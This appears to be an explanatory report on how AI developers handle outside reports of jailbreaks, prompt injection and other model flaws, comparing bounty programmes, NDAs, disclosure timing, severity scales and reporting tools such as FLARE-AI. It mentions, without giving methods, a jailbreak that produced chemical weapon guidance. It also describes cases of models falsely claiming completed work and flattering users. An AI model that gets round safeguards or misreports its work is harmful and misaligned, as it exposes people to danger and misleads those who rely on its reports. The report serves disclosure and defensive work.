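| Anthropic's private safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | No deadline | Yes |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for hacking | Anthropic planned round-the-clock monitoring of its key channels | No, but finders agree the date of publication with Anthropic |
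| Anthropic's safety mailboxes | Jailbreaks and other safety concerns | Unclear | The policies mention none |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse in AI products | Google promises a prompt response and regular updates | No, but Google expects notice before publication |
| Google's feedback button | Problems with content, including jailbreaks | No | No |
| Meta's bug bounty | Privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data | No deadline | No, but finders must give Meta reasonable time to investigate |
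| SpaceXAI's bug bounty | Security flaws | Usually within about a day | No, but findings stay confidential until the company closes the report |
| SpaceXAI's safety mailbox | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and other model safety issues | Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply | The policy mentions none |

OpenAI also has a form that lets any user report objectionable content, and a bounty for conventional security flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added the Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not count as security flaws. It mostly covers agents, which are products that act on a user's behalf. SecurityWeek lists the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex among them. For example, OpenAI accepts a report that an attacker's text can hijack someone else's agent if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead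 directly to user harm and the finder can point to separate, practical steps that would fix them.

OpenAI used to run temporary campaigns for jailbreaks on biological risks. In July it made the latest one a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To earn that reward, a researcher has to apply, sign an NDA and find a single technique that defeats the safeguards on OpenAI's chosen set of test questions.

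Anthropic has closed an older disclosure programme and now sends finders to its public bug bounty. The bounty's rules, published on 7 May 2026, exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and direct those reports to the "modelbugbounty" mailbox. But Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) names a different mailbox, "usersafety", for the same purpose. In both documents, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but this promise may not cover reports about the model's behaviour.

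Anthropic's private bounty pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak on biological questions. Members may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but little else. The cyber jailbreak programme, which Anthropic opened as the suspension of Fable 5 ended, pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without an NDA and report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic had to convince the US government that it could handle such reports. The timing is consistent with this explanation, though Anthropic may also have known that many security researchers expect to publish and would not join a programme that prevented it.

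Google launched its AI bug bounty in October 2025. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products under an earlier programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The largest rewards are for "rogue actions" in its main products, such as an attack that makes an AI assistant change a victim's data. Google also wants reports of jailbreaks and alignment problems, but it asks for them through the feedback tools in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

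Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools for reporting a bad answer. A user can give the answer a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no confirmation and cannot find out whether anyone acted. Google also has a form for legal complaints, where it warns that it may do nothing. Neither tool has a place to describe how a jailbreak was done, which is what an engineer would most need to know.

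Meta's bounty pays between $500 and $30,000. The Future of Life Institute praises Meta in its report's summary because the bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but in the detailed comparison it describes the programme as limited to privacy and security. The narrower description is probably right, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that Meta excludes jailbreaks. The institute lists a mailbox for reports about Meta's older Llama models, and notes that Meta had not updated these arrangements since releasing a newer model, Muse Spark.

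SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) separates reports of security flaws from reports of problems with the model most clearly. Its security page offers up to $20,000 for a critical security flaw reported through the HackerOne platform. For jailbreaks and other problems with the model, it gives only the safety team's address.

A finder can also report to an outside programme. 0DIN's *Program Scope* describes a bounty programme, run by the software organisation Mozilla, that covers models from many companies. It pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A jailbreak that OpenAI might buy for $50,000 could earn a small fraction of that at 0DIN, but the finder would not need OpenAI to accept them first.

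### A serious report and an automated reply

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety mailbox. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers. One, which he had partly blacked out, showed step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

xAI has described its handling of reports only in general terms. On its *Trust & Safety* page, it invites people to report safety issues and promises, "We take every report seriously." In June 2026 the company published a risk framework (xAI, 2026) that lists feedback from outsiders through its "appropriate reporting channels" and monitoring of public comments on X among its ways of detecting incidents. In the framework, xAI also promises that staff will investigate critical incidents. The company does not appear to have responded publicly to Barton-Cooper's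 account.

Staff may have read the report and fixed the problem without telling him. But he had sent his evidence about a chemical weapon to the address that the company gives for this kind of flaw, and he had no way to learn whether the danger remained. A finder with an ordinary software bug could expect a better response, since SpaceXAI's security bounty usually sorted new reports within about a day and resolved them within about three weeks, according to figures from 2025 that the Future of Life Institute cites.

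Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging such reports. If a jailbreak later contributed to an attack, a written record that the company knew about it could help victims prove negligence. The incentive is plausible, but they give no evidence that it explains xAI's silence, which could also result from an understaffed safety team.

### What 264 AI companies accept

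The five developers are better organised than most of the industry. Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They chose the companies from nine product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, to avoid relying on companies' own claims to use AI. They looked for a policy on each company's website, in the standard file where websites post security contacts, on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

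The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws or AI products in their policies. Companies that provide models did much better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel. Of the companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

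Piao and colleagues recorded which flaws each company accepted and which it excluded in the policies that mentioned AI. To check their method, two of them independently classified the same 100 passages, and their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives some of the results.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
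|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction puts the acceptance rate for hallucination at 17%, but one acceptance and six exclusions make 14%. All these percentages come from small numbers. If one company reversed its position on jailbreaks, the share that put them in scope would rise from 27% to 36%. The broad pattern is more reliable. Companies accepted a flaw 91% of the time when they defined it by the security rule it broke, such as a rule against accessing someone else's data, and much less often when the flaw was something the model had said.

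The companies' most common reason for refusing reports, given by eight, was that the finder could not show enough impact. Seven described the behaviour as expected, five objected that such results are hard to reproduce, and two said they could not patch the flaw directly.

These exclusions cover many publicly reported AI failures. Piao and colleagues matched the companies with 320 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the cases, but only 5% of all the companies accepted reports of these problems. The database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably misses many security flaws that companies fixed quietly.

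#### Three profiles

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups:

- Proactive companies (46, or 17%) explain how they treat AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and offer guidance or examples. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, keep AI problems out of their bounties but provide an unpaid alternative.
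- Silent companies (115, or 44%) have a way to report flaws but do not mention AI in their own policies. Some accept AI reports anyway. The maker of the coding tool Cursor fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection, although its policy did not mention AI.
- Restrictive companies (103, or 39%) either have no channel or refuse AI reports.

The last label is rather harsh, because only seven of the 103 companies refused AI reports outright, and one of those, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 96, many of which may be young companies that have not set one up yet. The proactive group is also less welcoming than its name implies, since it includes Google, which excludes jailbreaks. The profiles are a better guide to how clearly a company states its rules than to how much it accepts.

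The study's policy data end in August 2025, before Google's AI bounty, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme began. OpenAI probably no longer belongs among the companies that offer only an unpaid alternative.

### Twelve forms compared

Reporting requirements vary by channel. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Only three, run by Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, let the finder remain anonymous. The forms ranged from 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (a form from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government).

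A long form takes the finder more time to complete but can save the recipient time. MITRE's form covers much of what an engineer would need, whereas a short form may lead to several rounds of questions. The length of the form matters most for a transferable flaw, because the finder has to give each developer much of the same information in a different format.

Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. OpenAI's form for objectionable content, the one an ordinary user is most likely to find, had no arrangement for coordinating with other organisations.

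Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients told the researchers that they needed this to decide which reports were urgent. Only the AI Incident Database warned finders about sexual images of children, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence, though Google directs reports of them to a separate legal form. Someone who saved such images from Grok in order to report them could have broken the law.

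The researchers looked at most of these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have changed since. The Anthropic form they examined was part of the disclosure programme the company has now closed.

### Google's case against a bounty for jailbreaks

Google has explained more fully than most developers why it excludes problems with content from its reward programme. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it said it did not consider such a programme "the right format" for these problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's view that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Piao and colleagues found two further reasons in Google's policies: a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who tries it, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

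A bounty works best when engineers can reproduce a bug, fix it and close the report. A single fact invented by a model gives them little to fix, and a company that paid for every one would soon have more reports than it could read. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can learn from a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The classifier that Anthropic trained to stop Amazon's bypass partly supports their argument, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

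The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is weaker. It makes sense if someone coaxes a chatbot into being rude to them, but not if the answer contains instructions for hurting other people. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown that a developer can run a bounty for jailbreaks by limiting it to the most dangerous kinds and defining success in advance.

Google's reasons also concern paying for reports and fixing problems, which are separate from receiving reports. Google could decline to pay for jailbreaks and still let a finder describe the method and get confirmation that the report was received.

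An earlier Google policy, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, came closer to this. It states that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", and Piao and colleagues took their paper's title from it. They present the phrase as a reason for keeping harmful content out of scope, but Google used it to introduce a programme that accepted reports of abuse. Google argued that it should keep a useful feature and add protections against large-scale misuse, so it wanted reports of where those protections were missing.

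### Who decides how serious a report is

Developers usually grade reports themselves. Some publish part of their grading method for conventional flaws. Google sets a base reward by product and type of flaw, then multiplies it by 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 according to the quality of the report. An excellent report of a flaw with a $20,000 base reward would earn $24,000, and a bonus for novelty can bring the total to $30,000. SpaceXAI's security staff place each flaw on a five-by-five grid of impact and likelihood.

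Finders know less about how developers grade jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic use criteria that participants cannot see. Developers like to announce that their safeguards have withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at the companies, finds that they listen but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

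The grade a developer gives a report may tell the finder little, as an older case at xAI shows. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison quotes a security researcher who reported in 2024 that attackers could use prompt injection to manipulate Grok's answers and leak information. The researcher answered xAI's questions for several weeks before xAI closed every report as "Informational", a grade that earns no payment under its current rules. The researcher then published the findings. A finder can't tell from that grade alone whether xAI thought an attack unlikely, harmless or too hard to prevent.

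#### The severity scale of June 2026

Shared criteria could make such decisions easier to challenge. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic set out four criteria for the jailbreak scale it was drafting with its partners:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
2. Breadth is the number of different attacks for which the same technique works.
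3. Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a real attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

A fuller draft from Anthropic turns these criteria into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from 0 for "informational" to 4 for "critical". An assessor scores the jailbreak on each criterion, and the total determines a minimum level. The assessor may raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

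Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a higher level. The same jailbreak would receive a 0 today, because every security scanner can already detect the flaw. The same model behaviour can therefore become less serious as other tools improve.

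If weaker models could produce the same results, as Anthropic argued in defence of Fable 5, Amazon's bypass would score at or near 0 on this scale. But the score depends on how hard the assessor's test tasks are. If the developer chooses the tasks, it still has an incentive to find a low score, even on a shared scale.

A technique scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it secret, and gets the full score if anybody can look it up. This describes the immediate danger fairly, but it also means, awkwardly, that a finder whose report the developer has ignored could raise its severity rating by publishing it.

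The scale covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks. It doesn't apply to a model that flatters people or lies about its work, because neither behaviour gives an attacker any ability.

### One harmless fault, tried at each developer

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot with access to her calendar to enter the birthdays of 12 relatives. It tells her that all 12 are in the calendar, but the calendar is empty. She repeats the request in 20 new conversations, and the chatbot makes the same false claim in six. Nobody has attacked the system, and the worst result so far is a late birthday card. The same fault would matter much more if she had asked it to cancel a medical appointment.

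If the chatbot were OpenAI's, she could describe the fault on the general content form. The security bounty would not apply, because nobody had gained access to anything. The Safety Bug Bounty covers harmful actions by agents, but the finder must show plausible and material harm, and in this case the agent did nothing. She would have a better chance under its case-by-case clause, but she would need a more serious example than birthdays and a specific remedy, such as making the program check the calendar before it reports success. She could not easily propose the broader remedy of training the model to be honest about its work.

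Anthropic's public bounty excludes hallucinations, and its jailbreak programmes don't apply to this finder's case. She could write to one of the two safety mailboxes, which accept other safety concerns if the report has enough detail to reproduce them. Her 20 trials would help with that. She might not get an acknowledgement.

At Google she would probably have to use the thumbs-down button. The label "Took a harmful action" doesn't fit her problem well, because the chatbot took no action, and the button gives her no good way to submit the results of 20 conversations. Meta's bounty would not cover the fault either. SpaceXAI's safety mailbox might accept her report if the staff regarded a false claim as a safety issue.

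In bounty rules online in December 2024, Microsoft listed cases in which a model "pretends to run arbitrary code" among those that do not normally earn a reward. Four months later, Transluce found o3 doing much the same. Under such rules, its study might have earned nothing as a bounty report.

The user could also submit her case to the AI Incident Database. It covers systems from any company and would let her stay anonymous, but its editors cannot make a developer fix anything. Posting the screenshots on social media would take a few minutes, and other users could try the same request that day and compare results.

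## Should a finding be published at once, later or never?

Some findings are riskier to publish than others because readers could use them to do more harm. The user whose calendar stayed empty could post her screenshots without putting anyone at risk. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, so he could not safely publish it, even after xAI sent him only an automated reply.

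Software researchers argued about publication long before AI developers faced the question. Albert recalls the dispute of thirty years ago in *Everything Old Is New Again*, a 2025 conference talk. Advocates of full disclosure wanted to publish at once because they believed companies would fix bugs only if someone exposed them. Companies objected that attackers would use the bugs before anyone could patch them. Most of the field settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and publishes after an agreed period for repairs, called an embargo. Some bug bounties have since gone further by requiring finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which can forbid publication permanently.

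### What each position has in its favour

Immediate publication warns users and puts pressure on the developer. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update within about five days, while screenshots of the model's flattery were circulating. Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software which found that disclosure led companies to release patches much faster. Finders who publish at once also don't have to wait for a developer that may never answer. Some people post flaws on social media so that nobody else announces them first, according to Longpre's *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*.

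An embargo keeps some of this pressure on the developer and gives it a head start over attackers. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing. Anthropic supports the principle of an embargo for flaws in other people's software, citing the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. It has published a policy for flaws its own models find, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

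Keeping a finding secret permanently makes most sense when publishing it would still be dangerous after the developer has fixed the flaw. Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them, and a published jailbreak can give other people ideas for a new one. Secrecy also makes it easier for a developer to let outsiders attack a defence before release, as Anthropic (2025) did with an updated set of safety classifiers.

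### Flattery and jailbreaks compared

No single rule suits every finding, because the harm depends on how often the flaw hurts people and how long it takes to fix. Suppose a flaw harms people *h*₁ times a day when the public knows about it and *h*₂ times a day when only the finder and the developer do. The developer takes *t*₁ days to fix it under public pressure and *t*₂ days in private. Publishing at once then leads to about *h*₁*t*₁ cases of harm, and reporting in private leads to about *h*₂*t*₂.

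When a model flatters users or invents facts, publishing the finding probably doesn't raise the rate of harm, because users run into the fault without trying. It may lower the rate, since people who have read about the fault can watch for it. If publicity also speeds up the repair, the harm ends sooner, which further favours publishing at once. The main danger is a false alarm, such as the 2023 test that seemed to show GPT-4 losing its ability to recognise prime numbers. Giving the developer a few days' notice might catch such a mistake, but a long embargo would leave users unwarned for little benefit.

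Suppose attackers use a jailbreak 100 times a day once it is public and twice a day while it is secret, and the developer takes 5 days to fix it if it is public and 60 if it is reported privately. With these invented numbers, immediate publication leads to 500 uses and private reporting to 120. But if the developer ignores the private report, the secret jailbreak also reaches 500 uses after 250 days and the uses continue, so an embargo needs an end date.

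Withholding a jailbreak protects people less if attackers can easily find another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Withholding still protects people somewhat, because a published recipe saves attackers work and helps those with little skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so published recipes would have dangerous readers.

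Publishing the details of a jailbreak also helps defenders less than publishing the details of a software bug. A company that reads about a bug in its web server can install a patch or switch the server off, but a ChatGPT customer cannot fix the model. Customers and officials mostly need to know that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and whether the developer fixed it, and a finder can publish all of that without explaining how to carry out the jailbreak.

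| | Flattery or fabrication | Working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Warns users and adds pressure, but a hurried finder may be wrong | Lets anyone use it before a fix exists |
| Publish after an embargo | Gives the developer time to check the claim, while users go unwarned | Limits misuse if the developer can fix it in time |
| Keep it private | Protects the developer's reputation more than the public | Protects the recipe, but can hide how often safeguards fail |

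Some findings help attackers only a little. The paper on emergent misalignment showed how to make GPT-4o broadly hostile, but only customers who could fine-tune the model could use the method, and they could already have trained it on harmful examples directly. OpenAI's researchers built on the published result within months.

### Why the software model fits AI imperfectly

Coordinated disclosure relies on the finder and the company being able to agree on whether a flaw exists, but with AI they often can't. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one email gives its maker almost no information, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to more training data. A report of a reliable way past the filter is more informative.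 Some faults are unacceptable even once, while others become a problem only when they form a pattern across many outputs.

This leaves room for error and bad faith on both sides. A finder can publish examples that look damning but fall within the normal error rate. A company can reject a valid report by citing statistics that no outsider can check and insisting that the system is working within its limits. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers state in advance what a model is for and what it should not do, and that an independent panel settle disputes. Organisers tried this at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where hundreds of people tested a model against such a description. The trial shows that the procedure can work at an organised event, but it is less clear that a company would accept a panel's ruling about its main product.

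An embargo also assumes that a fix will end the danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partly and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. The cause may lie in what the model learned in training rather than in a faulty line of code, so engineers may have to retrain the model, change its design or limit its uses. Anthropic's draft severity scale covers jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. An embargo of 45 or 90 days could easily end before developers finish such a repair.

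The way software flaws are recorded does not work well for AI models either. The security community gives each publicly known bug an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and users can look up whether their version of a product has the bug. Users of an online model often cannot see which version they are using, and once the developer changes it, nobody can reproduce the fault. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. A way of evading Cylance's malware detector received no CVE identifier, even though CERT/CC published a notice about it.

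*Position* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security flaws, goes further and argues that adapting the existing processes is "doomed to fail". It lists the question of who owns a vulnerability among the unresolved problems. Experience so far does not support so sweeping a conclusion. An ordinary embargo gave OpenAI time to block the ChatGPT exploit, although the memorised text remained in the model. The finder should therefore reassess the remaining danger when an embargo ends. If a jailbreak still works then, the finder can disclose that it exists and that the developer has not fixed it, but withhold the method.

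### The dispute over NDAs

Security officials have generally encouraged outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute broadly welcomed the bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. People disagree about what finders must give up to take part in these programmes.

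Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak too early could lead to serious harm, but they object that the NDAs have no end date and cover far more than the jailbreak itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* extends its NDA to "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's private programme bars members from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent. A researcher who found a serious failure could need permission to tell a government about it, even after the developer had fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such terms protect developers' reputations more than public safety.

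Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in their article why finders should promise silence in return for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", when they may not even earn a reward. She made a similar criticism of ordinary software bounties years earlier. Schneier's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* quotes a CSO magazine investigation in which she and other experts called this use of bounties a "perversion". Albert, a lawyer, argues that contracts requiring silence break the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, because the finder accepts a delay but never gets to publish. Albert wants bounty platforms to ban these contracts, and adds that companies cannot always enforce them.

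The developers have said little in public to defend the terms. OpenAI gave no reason for the NDA when it made its biology bounty permanent. Anthropic said in 2025 that it kept its programme invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback. That is a reason to limit the number of participants, but not to keep them silent afterwards. A better reason for secrecy is that a successful entry in a biology bounty contains answers that could help someone make a weapon, and those answers remain dangerous after the jailbreak stops working.

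Barton-Cooper and Gleave's alternative would keep that protection. Their NDA would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but finders could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose models have the same flaw. This looks like a good trade-off for the public, because an attacker learns very little from hearing that a jailbreak worked in May and failed in June, though the disclosure may embarrass the developer.

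Joining these programmes is optional, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher who stays outside them has no safe way to report a jailbreak for chemical or biological weapons directly to a developer. That claim is too strong for Anthropic, which has mailboxes for jailbreaks and said in May 2025 that it would also accept reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums. But someone who reports to a mailbox gets no payment and no assurance of a reply.

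The NDAs may also keep some good testers away. One user on the forum Hacker News wrote that the work matched their interests but that an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". A few comments are not enough to establish how many people stay out for this reason. Anthropic has warned that people who find jailbreaks might sell them on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels, so developers have their own reasons to make the terms attractive.

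### Flaws that affect several developers

NDAs may also prevent a finder who has reported a transferable flaw to one developer from warning the others. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the NDAs for the biology bounties do not clearly allow such warnings. By contrast, Anthropic promises in its public security bounty never to restrict reports about similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services, and its programme for cyber jailbreaks also lets finders tell other developers. The strictest rules therefore apply to biological risks, where failing to warn another developer could matter most.

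Reporting a flaw can take a lot of work even for a finder with no NDA. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The finder may not know every organisation to tell. Longpre's talk gives the example of a jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and on two generations of Meta's Llama. If someone has tampered with training data, the companies that supplied it may need to know, as may firms such as Cursor and Perplexity that build products on other companies' models.

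Telling more organisations about a finding protects more users but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report, an invented figure, a report sent to 12 recipients would leak about 21.5% of the time (1 − 0.98¹²). Everyone would also have to wait for the slowest recipient before publication was safe. For Llama, publication may never be safe, since people can download the model and keep running an old copy whatever Meta does.

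Developers can warn each other privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks among the flaws that members agreed in 2025 to share. The forum's later *Progress Update* says that members had shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their safety work. The exchanges are confidential, so someone who reports a flaw to one company cannot tell whether the report reached the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the system. Developers outside the forum would still need a separate warning.

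### The proposals of March 2025

In March 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors from universities, companies and nonprofits proposed a reporting system for AI modelled partly on software security. Longpre and Appel summarise its three parts:

- A standard flaw report would give the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. Tags would help the recipient decide what to fix first. For bad outputs, the finder would add statistics on how often they appear.
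- Each developer would run a disclosure programme with a broad scope and published rules for testers. Finders could report anonymously and keep in touch with the company while its staff reproduced and fixed the flaw, which an ordinary mailbox does not allow. The developer would also promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could help, including data suppliers, developers, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would set the delay before publication for sensitive flaws and consider developers' requests for more time.

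The center would decide when to publish, rather than leaving it to the finder, who may want credit quickly, or the developer, who may want no publicity at all. But it could not make a developer fix anything unless a law or contract gave it that power. Its main way to pressure a developer would be to publish the finding, which is hard to do when a jailbreak is too dangerous to describe.

### FLARE-AI

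Zhu, Longpre and their colleagues released a demonstration version of such a system, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026. It is a free, open-source website where anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team changed confusing terms and added an "unknown" option for people who could not identify the model.

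A report begins with three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the flaw involves sexual images of children, real or artificial. If it does, the site refuses the report and directs the user to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine the type of report:

| | Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | No malicious use is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has already occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
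| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The false claim about the birthdays would be a hazard, and a new jailbreak would be a vulnerability. Users must fill in six fields and can fill in as many as 30. The site shows only the fields that suit the type of report, so a person reporting a hazard is not asked about attackers. Users rate the severity for individuals and for society separately. Academics asked for this during the design because a fault such as flattery can look trivial in one conversation and still do serious damage across millions.

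The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and it suggests recipients, such as the developer of any model named in the report. The user decides who gets the report and can download it without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI keeps no copy. One sample report describes how researchers extracted part of the internal weights of OpenAI models. It lists the severity as high and states that the finders intend to publish within 30 days, a detail that recipients had said they needed.

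#### The link to CERT/CC

FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to handle reports of software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and a sister team for AI security review the reports that arrive this way. If they think a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their products. They can also issue a CVE number and a public notice.

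This could help a lot with transferable flaws. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute and advised the project, points out that someone who finds a flaw in one system isn't checking all the other vendors' systems. CERT/CC can do that. It is probably best suited to handling flaws that resemble software vulnerabilities, and a chatbot's tendency to flatter people would not fit easily into the CVE numbering system.

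#### Recipients and use so far

At launch, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the site sent reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, and did not name them. CERT/CC's system is one confirmed destination. Longpre and colleagues also say that they worked with MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face (a site that hosts models), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that several of their collaborators had committed to connect. Staff at developers commented on the design, but their companies may not act on the reports.

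There appear to be no published figures on how many reports people have filed or whether any has led to a fix. Longpre and colleagues left the project's effect on reporting rates and on how quickly reports are handled to future research. In August Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as "early-stage". It has a working design and one strong partner, but no one has yet shown that reports sent through it get flaws fixed sooner.

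#### Doubts about volume, false reports and participation

An easier form will bring in more reports, and many may be useless. Security researchers told the designers that a flood of reports with only small differences in the prompt or the answer could overwhelm the system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning, since a search for exact copies would miss most of them. AI tools can also write plausible reports about flaws that do not exist. Anthropic already reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports in its security bounty, and requires a working demonstration. That rule would suit a jailbreak better than a subtle bias, which a finder can establish only with many trials.

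Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central channel for reporting flaws could attract attackers, and that people could misuse the ability to send reports widely. FLARE-AI reduces the first risk by storing nothing, but every recipient still has a copy of the report. The designers also expect large organisations to connect their systems more easily than small developers.

The Frontier Model Forum raises a different concern in an issue brief. It warns that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response serve different purposes, and that a system that mixes them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. FLARE-AI's early questions partly address this concern by separating incidents from flaws that have harmed nobody. But if a developer's security team isn't responsible for complaints about flattery, and no other staff are either, better routing will not get those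 complaints handled.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would verify finders' identities and accept jailbreaks all year round. Its staff, with help from outside specialists, would grade each jailbreak against a common published standard, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay a reward from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each company took to fix them.

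These figures could be the most useful part. Under an NDA, a developer can now announce that its safeguards survived outside testing without revealing how many attacks succeeded. Regular statistics would make that harder without showing attackers how to repeat the attacks. Someone other than the developer would also judge finders' work. But if developers paid for the rewards, the clearinghouse would depend on the companies whose failures it counted, so it would need other funding or firm rules to protect its independence.

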